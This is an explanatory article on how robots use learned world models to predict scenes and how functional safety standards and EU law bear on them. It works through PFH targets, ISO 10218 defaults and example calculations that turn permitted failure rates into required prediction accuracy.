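# Reliability requirements for robots and other embodied AI around people, and whether current world models meet them

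## What world models are and how robots use their predictions

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid, a drone or a self-driving car. Some embodied AI systems contain a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, usually in response to a given action. For example, before a robot arm moves a cup across a table, the model predicts where the cup, the table and the gripper would be afterwards, and the system uses that prediction to decide whether to make the move. If people share the space, a wrong prediction can lead to an injury. Safety engineering deals with how often such failures are acceptable.

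The idea of a world model is older than AI. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford University policy brief, trace it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and test actions on it before taking them. Researchers still disagree about what the term covers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes two meanings: some researchers use the term mainly for an internal description that makes sense of the present scene, others for a way of predicting the future. The team puts understanding first, arguing that a system can generate plausible futures and still have the causes wrong. The glossary in NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* uses the narrower, predictive sense, which suits robots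 better because they act on the forecast.

### One step, then many

Take a robot arm in front of a cup. The model receives an observation (the latest camera pictures, usually with the position of the arm itself) and a candidate action, say "move the gripper three centimetres to the left". It returns a prediction of the next state of the scene. RoboJEPA, a family of world models from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, works this way, and Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, write the step as

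ẑₜ₊₁ = g(z₁…zₜ, a₁…aₜ, s₁…sₜ)

Here z stands for the encoded camera images up to the present time t, a for the actions, s for the positions of the robot's own parts, and g for the neural network. The hat on ẑ marks a prediction. The last action need not have happened yet, so a system can predict the result of a movement without making it.

To look further ahead, the system feeds the prediction back in as if it were an observation, adds another candidate action and computes the next state. A sequence of predictions made this way is called a rollout, and the length of time it covers is the prediction horizon. Zholus and colleagues score their models on nine-step rollouts, which cover a little under two seconds at five steps a second, an example rate given in the paper. From the second step on, the model works from its own output, so an early mistake affects every later prediction. RoboJEPA's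 training includes such rollouts to make the network more robust to its own errors.

A forecast can also be wrong because the model starts from a wrong guess about its surroundings. The Shanghai team describes this problem using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical framework in which the environment has a true state, each action changes that state, and the machine receives only a partial view of it. For example, a camera on a robot arm may not show a child behind the counter. The model has to fill in what the view leaves out, and if it guesses wrong about who is in the room, its rollout will be wrong even if it predicts the physics well.

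### Pictures or compressed states

Some world models, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 4, predict images or video. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the model on 27 October. It generates a scene with sound in real time, and the user moves through the scene and changes it with typed instructions. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page lists several limits, including that objects can shift or drift as a simulation runs on, sessions last a few minutes, and the model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in the previous version.

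Genie's two-minute figure and the two-second figure measure different things. The two minutes are how long an invented scene stays consistent with itself, whereas a robot needs predictions that match the actual room.

Nvidia's Cosmos 3 family is more directly relevant to robots. The company published new interactive versions on 5 November (Joshi, 2026, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*). One of them, Sim-Bimanual, predicts video frames directly from the 59 joint values used to control a robot, according to the software developer O’Shei (2026) in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*.

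Other world models, such as the current RoboJEPA, predict a compressed internal state, often called a latent state, without generating an image. RoboJEPA uses an encoder that Meta trained beforehand and then left unchanged. The encoder divides each camera image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and describes each patch with 1,664 learned numbers. The world model predicts the next set of those numbers. The state is compressed in the sense that the encoder discards detail, although the list of numbers is still long.

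*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which describes the predecessor of RoboJEPA, argues that predicting in latent space lets a model focus on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. A model that must generate every pixel also spends effort on unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Latent prediction is also faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning takes about 16 seconds per action with V-JEPA 2's robot version, compared with about four minutes when planning by generating pixels under comparable conditions. RoboJEPA's largest version takes several seconds to plan several steps on multiple processors, which its developers say is not real time. An adult walks more than a metre in a second, so near people the scene may have changed before the plan is ready.

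A drawback of the latent approach is that people can't view the predictions directly. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn predicted states back into video, but the decoder has to generate three of every four frames itself, so the video only partly reflects the prediction. And if the encoder leaves a thin cable or a fingertip out of its description of the scene, the predictor can't take it into account. Video models produce output that is easy to inspect, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a generated scene can look convincing without stable geometry or correct physics. They conclude that each design needs its own kind of evaluation.

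### What the predictions are for

Choosing actions is the use that most resembles Craik's idea. RoboJEPA's planner receives one photograph of the desired result, such as the cup standing on a plate. It draws many random sequences of actions, computes a rollout for each, and measures how far the last predicted state is from the encoded photograph. It keeps the closest sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats this several times (the cross-entropy method). The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, takes new pictures, and plans again. Altogether, this takes thousands of runs of the model.

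In this use, a wrong prediction matters when it changes the ranking of the candidate actions. If the model places every outcome two centimetres too far to the right, the best action may still rank first. The harmful errors are those that make a bad action score well. A search through thousands of candidates tends to find them because it keeps the highest-scoring actions, including those that score well only by mistake. Zholus and colleagues saw a similar problem on a real robot. With the planner's settings fixed, the robot often opened its gripper after a successful grasp and dropped the object when it used the smaller models. It kept the gripper closed only with models of at least two billion parameters. Planning again after each movement can correct an error if the correction comes before contact. RoboJEPA's score measures only the distance to the goal picture and has no term for injury,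 so even a perfect forecast that the arm will strike someone's shoulder would not by itself rule the action out.

A world model can also warn of danger while the robot works. The system predicts what will happen if the robot carries out its planned action, and slows or stops the robot if the arm is predicted to come too close to a person. Because the system compares the predicted distance with a limit, the distance itself must be accurate, and ranking candidate actions correctly doesn't help. The prediction must also arrive within a fraction of a second. A false alarm stops the robot unnecessarily, which wastes time and may tempt an operator to switch the warning off, while a missed danger lets the arm keep moving towards the person.

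Rare events make this use harder. The Shanghai team points out that the safety-critical failures a warning is meant to catch may never appear in a fixed set of training data. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), a researcher at the University of York, adds that a model may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions without learning what causes them. An engineer who has to justify the system needs to know what happens to safety when visibility drops below the level at which the developers validated the car, and whether the car can recognise that it has left those conditions. Zou considers good prediction a foundation for confidence in the system's safety, but not a substitute for it.

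Finally, engineers can use a world model away from the robot, to simulate the real world while they train or test another system. The self-driving company Waymo (2026) describes a model built on Genie 3 that generates camera images and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its engineers can replay a recorded drive and simulate what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also generate events that hardly ever occur in recorded driving, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. These are the company's own claims about its product. The work on robots is at an earlier stage. Google DeepMind shows an experiment in which a language model writes a step-by-step plan for a task and Genie 4 renders the robot carrying it out.

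A wrong prediction in a simulator causes no immediate harm, but the later damage is more widespread. If simulated cups are easier to grip than real ones, a robot trained on them will squeeze too lightly in every kitchen where it is installed, yet it will pass a test in the same simulator. Zhang and colleagues write that every system trained inside the model, and every certificate that relies on it, silently inherits the flaw. Speed matters much less in a simulator, and engineers can check samples against real recordings, which a robot cannot do while moving.

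So no single accuracy figure makes a world model reliable enough for every use. The same model might be accurate enough for deciding where to put a cup but useless for deciding when the arm must stop.

### Robots that act without a world model

Many robots make no explicit forecast. They run a policy, a network that maps the current camera pictures and an instruction directly to movements. If such a robot knocks over a glass, the mistake can't be traced to a wrong explicit forecast. The most common kind of policy is the vision-language-action model, which starts from a network trained on pictures and text. A recent example is Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July.

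Zholus and colleagues also tested two policies of this kind as reference points, not as a direct comparison with their own models. One of them, π0.5, succeeded in 53% of its attempts to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, but in none of its attempts to just lift one. The researchers suspect the wording of the instruction caused these failures, because the verb "lift" is rare in π0.5's training data. A better model of physics would not fix a language failure of that kind.

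The two designs have begun to overlap. On 9 November, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced Nvidia's GR00T 2, one of a class called world-action models, which generate future video and the robot's movements together. Other systems use prediction only as a training aid. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) cites FastWAM, whose policy benefited from learning to predict the future even though its developers removed the prediction step before deployment.

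A robot's published success rate doesn't measure how often its world model is wrong or how often the robot endangers people. According to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts across 50 tasks with no demonstrations on that robot, and in 95% after five demonstrations per task. The remaining 5% of attempts may have failed because of a bad forecast, a bad movement that followed a good forecast, or a gripper that slipped. Dropping a toy would count as a failure even though it harms nobody, and an attempt could count as a success even if the arm swung past someone's face.

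### The vocabulary of functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems that must work when someone needs them. The discussion below relies on five of its terms.

- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm. A moving arm that could pin a hand against the table is a hazard, even if it has never touched anyone.
- A **safety function** is a function of a machine whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury. One example is a laser scanner that stops the arm when a person steps into a marked zone.
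- A **dangerous failure** leaves a safety function unable to protect when it is needed. The person steps into the zone, the switch that should cut the motor's power is stuck, and the arm keeps moving.
- A **random hardware failure** comes from wear or a chance defect, and engineers can assign a rate to it from component data. The contacts of that switch may weld together after years of use.
- A **systematic failure** is built in by design, software or training, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. A person detector trained almost entirely on standing adults may miss a worker who kneels, today and every other day.

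A scanner that stops the arm for no reason has also failed, but not dangerously. Whether a world model's errors are dangerous depends on how the robot uses it. If the model only chooses where the cup goes and a separate scanner stops the arm, the model's errors are a nuisance as long as the scanner works. But a model that issues the warning itself is part of a safety function, and each danger it misses is a dangerous failure.

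A world model's wrong predictions are mostly systematic, although the computer that runs it can fail at random like any other hardware. RoboJEPA is deterministic, so the same pictures and actions always give the same prediction. Replacing the computer would not correct a wrong prediction, and a second copy of the model, installed to check the first, would make the same mistake at the same moment. Models that generate video by random sampling vary from run to run, but the same gaps in training affect every run.

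A table of component failure rates therefore cannot supply a failure rate for a world model, because how often a systematic error occurs depends on how often the conditions that trigger it arise. A detector that misses kneeling workers might run for years in a warehouse aisle without incident but fail several times a shift in a workshop where people repair machines at floor level.

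## Failure rates that safety standards require

Machinery standards grade a safety function by its PFH, the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A PFH of 10⁻⁶ means an average of one dangerous failure in a million hours. ISO 13849-1, from the International Organization for Standardization, divides these rates into five performance levels (PL), from PL a, the least demanding, to PL e. The IEC 61508 family, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, instead uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and its machinery standard, IEC 62061, uses SIL 1 to SIL 3.

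| Performance level | Corresponding SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Average interval at the upper limit, running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | about 1 year |
| b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |
| c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 years |
| d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
| e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |

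The intervals are averages over many machines, so no single part has to last that long. If a company runs 1,000 robots for 4,000 hours a year each, the fleet runs for four million hours a year. At the highest failure rate that PL d allows, the company should expect about four dangerous failures a year.

A dangerous failure can injure someone only if a person steps into the zone a safety device guards while the protection is down. If the circuit behind a laser scanner breaks while the hall is empty, and a self-test finds the fault before the morning shift, nobody gets hurt.

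The PFH of a safety function is the sum of the PFHs of every part in the chain from sensor to motor. For example, a scanner with a PFH of 1 × 10⁻⁷, a controller with 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ and switches with 2 × 10⁻⁷ give a total of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d. If a world model replaced part of the controller's logic, its PFH plus that of the remaining parts would have to stay below the PL d limit.

### How a designer chooses the level

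ISO 13849-1 includes a method for setting the required performance level using three questions: how bad the injury could be, how often or for how long someone is exposed to the hazard, and whether the person could avoid the harm once the danger starts. Each question has two possible answers, and the combination gives the required level.

| Exposure and chance of avoiding harm | Slight injury, normally reversible | Serious injury, normally irreversible, or death |
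|---|---|---|
| Rare exposure, avoidable | a | c |
| Rare exposure, hardly avoidable | b | d |
| Frequent exposure, avoidable | b | d |
| Frequent exposure, hardly avoidable | c | e |

An arm that could crush a finger and works beside someone all day requires PL d if it moves slowly enough for the person to pull their hand away, and PL e if it doesn't. IEC 62061 assigns points for similar factors, and also for how likely the hazardous event is.

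A world model can affect the third answer. People learn the path of a robot that repeats one program, and they keep out of its way. A robot that plans each movement from scratch is harder to predict, so a designer has less reason to assume that people will avoid it.

### What ISO 10218 requires of industrial robots

ISO 10218 gives designers of industrial robots default levels, so they don't have to start from this method. ISO published the current edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings.

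The previous edition required PL d for nearly every safety-related control function. Part 2 now assigns a level to each function separately. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, the defaults include:

- PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop, which a device such as a scanner triggers automatically;
- PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand;
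- PL d or SIL 2 for the function that limits a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres a second.

A designer can depart from a default, but this takes a more thorough risk assessment and more documentation. IBF Solutions calls the list of levels informative, but the contents page of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) marks the annex on safety function performance as normative. ISO's marking takes precedence, so the annex is part of the requirements and not optional for manufacturers.

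For a world model, the protective stop matters most. If the model's forecast triggers the stop before the arm reaches a person, the default requirement for the whole function is PL d. The emergency stop has a lower default, and it helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

*The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two safety specialists at the automation company KEBA, gives three ways to meet the revised minimum. A manufacturer can use PL d with a category 3 architecture, in which a single fault doesn't disable the protection, or SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault. The third option is SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, or about one dangerous failure in 2.3 million hours, which is less than half the maximum rate that PL d allows.

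The two specialists explain that the category 3 architecture is no longer compulsory with a PFH that low. They ask whether robots will now get single-channel safety systems, which have no second path to the motor switch if the first one fails. KEBA published the interview a year before ISO published the standard, so the figure applies to a draft.

#### Two classes of robot

Part 1 also separates very weak robots from all others. Class I robots pose little hazard by design, and IBF Solutions says their controls usually have to meet PL b. The draft limited Class I to a total moving mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres a second, according to *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* by KAN, a German occupational safety body. A robot that exceeds these limits belongs to Class II. IDEC, a manufacturer of control devices, names the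 same three criteria for the published edition. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) includes a compulsory test method for the force of Class I robots.

Most industrial robots fall into Class II. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition, and predicts that every robot manufacturer will have gaps to close.

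#### Limits on contact

The standard allows people and robots to share a space in several ways. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops to keep a minimum distance from people. Designers calculate this distance using the method in a compulsory annex. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only gently enough to avoid injury.

Part 2 contains force and pressure limits for this second method. IBF Solutions explains that the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces, and the force limits for broad or padded surfaces. The limits also depend on whether the person can move away, as when the robot bumps an upper arm, or is trapped, as when it clamps a hand against a table.

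The values come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO has merged into the new standard. It limited the force for clamping a hand to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and for clamping the face to 65 newtons. The limit for a brief bump against the hand was twice as high. The pressure values came from a study that measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain, so we can infer little from them about a toddler or a frail patient. In the 2025 edition, ISO lists the annex with the limits as informative, not mandatory.

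These limits are physical quantities that an engineer can measure on the finished robot, unlike a PFH. They also apply to the whole application. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because the same arm can be harmless when it holds a box of tissues and dangerous when it holds a hot metal bolt. A world model that predicts the arm's path correctly could therefore still get the hazard wrong if it has an error about what the gripper is holding.

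### Robots that ISO 10218 does not cover

ISO 10218 is written for workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited and the people near the robot are working adults. The catalogue entry for Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), lists medical and healthcare robots, service robots in places open to the public, and consumer products for the home as excluded. The default levels above therefore do not automatically apply to a robot that clears tables in a café or folds laundry in a flat. Part 1 also leaves out the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so even in a factory, a manufacturer needs other requirements to cover the platform's movement.

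The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots outside medicine: mobile servant robots that fetch and carry, physical assistant robots that help people move, and robots that carry a person. It also grades their safety functions by performance level. But household robots operate around children, visitors and pets, who haven't had the training a factory can give its staff.

Two-legged humanoids need power to stay upright. For most industrial robots, cutting the power is a safe response to a fault because the brakes hold the arm in place, but "if you do that with a humanoid, it can fall over and crush you," functional safety engineer Michele Silva told the Wall Street Journal in a report carried by Mint. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). The manufacturer Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram model first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses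 onto itself.

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. Mint reports that the ISO panel studying humanoid stability expects to publish its standard by mid-2028. Until then, manufacturers have to justify their own definition of a safe stop. Meeting a PFH target doesn't make a stop safe, because a power switch can meet PL d and still cause the robot to fall on someone when it cuts power.

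### Why a neural network has no PFH of its own

Engineers calculate a PFH mainly from random hardware failures. They need to know how often each component fails dangerously, how the components are connected, how many faults the automatic tests detect, and how likely one cause is to disable two channels at once.

For example, take a stop circuit with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years. Its failure rate is

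1 / (100 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

which is PL c. Now suppose that automatic tests catch 90% of the dangerous faults and stop the robot in time. Only a tenth of the original rate remains, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the circuit reaches PL d. (A full calculation also includes faults in the test equipment.)

The computer that runs a world model has a failure rate of this kind, but the model's learned parameters don't wear out. A low PFH for the computer doesn't reduce the model's systematic errors.

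Ordinary software doesn't wear out the way hardware does, and engineers have used it in safety functions for decades. The IEC 61508 family of standards sets rules for how programmers specify, write, review and test this software, with stricter rules at higher safety integrity levels. The average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) then covers the hardware, while confidence in the software comes from the development process.

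That approach works less well for a neural network. A programmer can check the line "stop if the distance is below 50 centimetres" against a written requirement, but a world model contains no such line. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) notes that developers of learned functions rely less on specifications and more on data. It adds that established functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and that some forbid it.

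Engineers could also measure the error rate by running the model in its operating domain, counting how often it misses a danger, and dividing by the hours of operation. This would give a failure rate for that site only, because the conditions that trigger errors may be more common at another site or after a change in routine. Component data don't have this weakness to the same degree, because a relay kept within its rated temperature and load doesn't fail more often when unfamiliar people are nearby.

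A supplier can give a rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) for the computer and, with enough evidence, an observed error rate for the model under stated conditions. Presenting the PFH as the reliability of the whole function would be misleading.

### What the guidance on AI offers instead

TR 5469 classifies AI by what it does in the system and by how well engineers can verify it, but doesn't assign it a failure rate. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts the report without changes, sets out the classification. The right-hand column below applies this classification to world models.

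| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible use of a world model |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Predicts a collision and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | Checks whether the scanner's readings are plausible |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | Simulates scenes to train a detector that later stops the arm |
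| B2 | A development tool for a function that can't decide automatically | Simulates scenes to develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | Plans movements while a separate scanner stops the arm |
| D | Separated so well that it can't affect the safety function | Shows a preview on an isolated computer |

Level C is easy to underestimate. The report's examples include an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose a planner sends the arm towards people ten times as often as an older program did. The scanner's PFH stays the same, but if the scanner has failed, someone is much more likely to need it before anyone notices the fault.

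The second part of the classification has three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology using existing safety standards. For Class II, existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to be Class II or III, although the software libraries that run them can be Class I.

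The class therefore determines whether a world model can be used to stop the arm. If its developers can show that additional tests and safeguards cover its weaknesses, the model is in Class II and could be used with those measures. If they can't, it's in Class III, and the report offers no solution at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing methods are enough for any class because the separation protects the safety function.

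Except at level D, the table in the report also assumes that learning ends before the system goes into use, because an updated model may no longer behave like the version the engineers tested. A robot that keeps updating its world model in a customer's kitchen would therefore fall outside levels A1 to C.

For Class II, the report describes a way to develop acceptance criteria. Developers define desirable properties for each of three stages, which are collecting the data, learning from it, and producing outputs. They then find methods to achieve and check those properties, and set criteria for accepting the results. A criterion can be numerical, such as a limit on the model's estimated uncertainty. The developers then have to argue that the criteria together reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

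The report names several general principles for judging that level. One, ALARP, requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Neither gives a number for a world model, and the two can lead to different answers. GAMAB can be hard to apply to a household robot, which may have no comparable predecessor.

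TR 5469 is a technical report, so a manufacturer can't certify a product against it. ISO and the IEC are developing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, that is meant to go further. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a development tool.

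The series was still unpublished in May 2026. DIN listed Part 1 as a planned document. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which collects examples, was a committee draft whose comment period had closed on 11 April.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, covers a problem that PFH doesn't measure. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance wasn't good enough for the situation. A typical case is a camera that has no fault but can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

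Most of a world model's dangerous errors can happen while every component works as designed. For example, a robot might predict that a ladder will stay upright when it is about to fall on someone.

Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances where a system's limitations lead to dangerous behaviour. They sort scenarios by whether each is hazardous and whether it is already known. For known hazardous scenarios, they can improve the system or restrict where it operates. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address because developers have to search for them, for example by driving many miles or generating unusual scenes, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

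The method suits robots well, but the standard was written for road vehicles and sets no general error rate. Developers choose the acceptance criteria and validation targets for the function they are building. A robot manufacturer who uses the method would still have to decide how many unforeseen dangers per thousand hours are tolerable in a given setting, such as a kitchen.

### What European law requires

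IBF Solutions reports that the EU listed both parts of ISO 10218 in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, under the Machinery Directive. A manufacturer who follows them can now presume that a robot meets the EU's legal safety requirements, but only for the requirements and hazards the standards cover.

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in, so manufacturers can't simply declare that they comply. It also requires a self-evolving control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.

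The wording fits a robot that keeps learning while it works. It applies less clearly if the developers freeze the world model before delivery, because the model's behaviour then stops evolving. A manufacturer could argue that the special rules don't cover a frozen model, even though it can make the same kinds of mistakes. The general safety requirements apply in both cases.

The AI Act adds a second set of rules. As adopted in 2024, it treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under certain EU product laws. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that it moves the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI. Which duties apply to a particular robot will depend on how the AI Act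 and the Machinery Regulation divide responsibility for machinery.

The 2024 text of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify a metric or a threshold. The provider has to state the accuracy level and the metric in the system's instructions. For a world model, the metric could be the average error in centimetres or the share of collisions it predicted.

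### No accuracy figure for a world model

None of these standards or laws specifies how accurate a world model must be. Their closest requirement is for a complete safety function, such as PL d for a protective stop. It limits dangerous failures per hour, whereas researchers usually score world models by the error or success rate of individual predictions.

A model that predicts correctly 99.9% of the time might therefore meet the requirement in one robot and fall far short of it in another. The outcome depends on how many predictions the robot makes in an hour, how often a person is close enough for a mistake to matter, and what other safeguards would stop the arm.

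## From a permitted failure rate to a required prediction accuracy

If engineers know how many dangerous failures per hour they can accept, they can calculate how often a prediction may be wrong. The calculation below is an illustration, not a rule from any standard. It counts encounters, meaning occasions when a person comes close enough to the machine for a wrong prediction to matter.

hazard rate per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a dangerous misprediction per encounter × probability that other protection also fails

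The first factor depends on the site and the second on the world model. The third covers anything else that could stop the robot, such as a separate laser scanner, and equals 1 if there is no such safeguard.

Suppose someone comes within reach of a robot arm once a minute, or 60 times an hour, and the target is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d. With no other protection, the model may fail in

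10⁻⁶ / 60 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸

of encounters, or one in 60 million. An independent protective layer that misses one demand in 1,000 raises the permitted figure to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 60,000.

If a model handled 99.9% of encounters correctly and all its errors were dangerous, it would make a dangerous error about every 17 hours at this site. Even with the extra layer, the dangerous failure rate would be 60 times the target.

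The permitted failure rate changes in proportion to the number of encounters. The last column of the table covers the case where 10% of mispredictions also defeat the second layer.

| Encounters per hour | No other protection | Independent layer that misses 1 demand in 1,000 | Same layer, but 10% of mispredictions also defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
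| 6 | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 600,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 6 million |
| 600 | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 60 million |

A specification for sensors contains a similar calculation. IEC (2019) describes IEC TS 62998-1 as covering safety-related sensors that protect people, including in public places such as metro stations. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose using its formula for machine learning:

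P > 1 − L/D

P is the probability of an acceptable output, L is the highest permitted PFH, and D is the number of times per hour the function has to act. With L = 10⁻⁶ and D = 60, the permitted error is again 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. The researchers caution that the specification isn't widely used and that each industry would have to discuss whether it suits machine learning.

Both calculations average over all encounters, so misses in a rare situation can be enough to exceed the permitted rate. Suppose 1% of the people who approach are kneeling, and the model misses one in 1,000 of them. Those misses occur in one of every 100,000 encounters. That is 600 times the rate permitted for the robot with no other protection, even if the model never misses anyone standing.

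### When one cause defeats both protections

The figure of one in 60,000 is valid only if the second layer fails independently of the model. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* describes a common-cause failure that would violate this condition. If a pallet blocks the camera that both the action model and the safety layer rely on, the safety layer may confirm the action model's mistake.

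If 10% of mispredictions also defeat the second layer, and it misses one in 1,000 of the rest, the probability that it fails after a misprediction is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101

The model may then fail in only 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, or about one in 6 million. With the layer, the model may now make ten times as many errors as it could without it, instead of a thousand times as many. Buying a better scanner would hardly help, because nearly all of the 0.101 comes from the shared cause. Moving the scanner where the pallet can't block it would help much more.

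A study of driverless freight trains shows how much can depend on independence. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day. Their design has three modules, each with two ways of processing camera images. If each way misses 4% of obstacles, and the misses are independent, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. For all three modules together, the hazard rate is

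(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times lower than their limit of 10⁻⁷. But if just one in 1,300 of a module's misses were also missed by the other two, those shared misses alone would reach the limit.

Gleirscher and colleagues name fog, snow and sandstorms as the common cause of failure that they can't remove. They expect the cameras to detect when an image has no visible shapes, and the train would then brake. For less obvious common causes, they propose a statistical test of whether the two methods in a module rely on the same pixels. Passing it would be useful evidence of independence, but two methods could use different pixels and still both miss a dark object at night. They also note that the railway standard EN 50129 allows redundancy as an argument only for random hardware faults.

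### Why accuracy per frame is misleading

Developers often score a model on each camera frame separately, but safety depends more on how the errors are distributed over time. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car's tracking software loses a stopped vehicle after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Over 1,000 frames, those 14 misses give the detector an accuracy of 98.6%, the same as if they had been spread out and done no harm.

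*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports the same pattern in car-following tests, where the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection. Long gaps are likely because successive frames resemble each other. If a cart hides half of a worker, the same half will still be hidden a tenth of a second later.

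Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calculates how often an aircraft system that warns pilots about no-entry signs on the ground may miss a sign in a single image. The system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if it finds it in at least six. It may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. From this, Pai derives that it may miss the sign in at most 10% of images.

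If the misses are independent, a detector at that limit fails to confirm about one sign in 20,000, which is well within the target. But if it misses the same 10% of signs in all 12 images, it fails to confirm one sign in ten, even though its accuracy per image is the same.

Pai acknowledges that successive images aren't independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says that engineers must check the requirements with realistic, correlated data. A detector could meet the limit per image and still be unsafe, so the limit for the whole taxi operation is essential.

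*The missing link* (2021), a safety case for car perception, deals with the problem by defining the hazard as a sequence of errors. It identifies patterns of missed frames and bounds how often they occur under a particular condition, such as rain. While it is raining, the errors caused by rain may be roughly independent of each other.

A suitable test of a robot's world model would count each whole encounter as one trial. The model passes if it warns while there is still time to stop and fails otherwise, regardless of how many individual frames it predicted accurately. Scoring whole encounters also suits rollouts, in which errors carry over from each step to the next.

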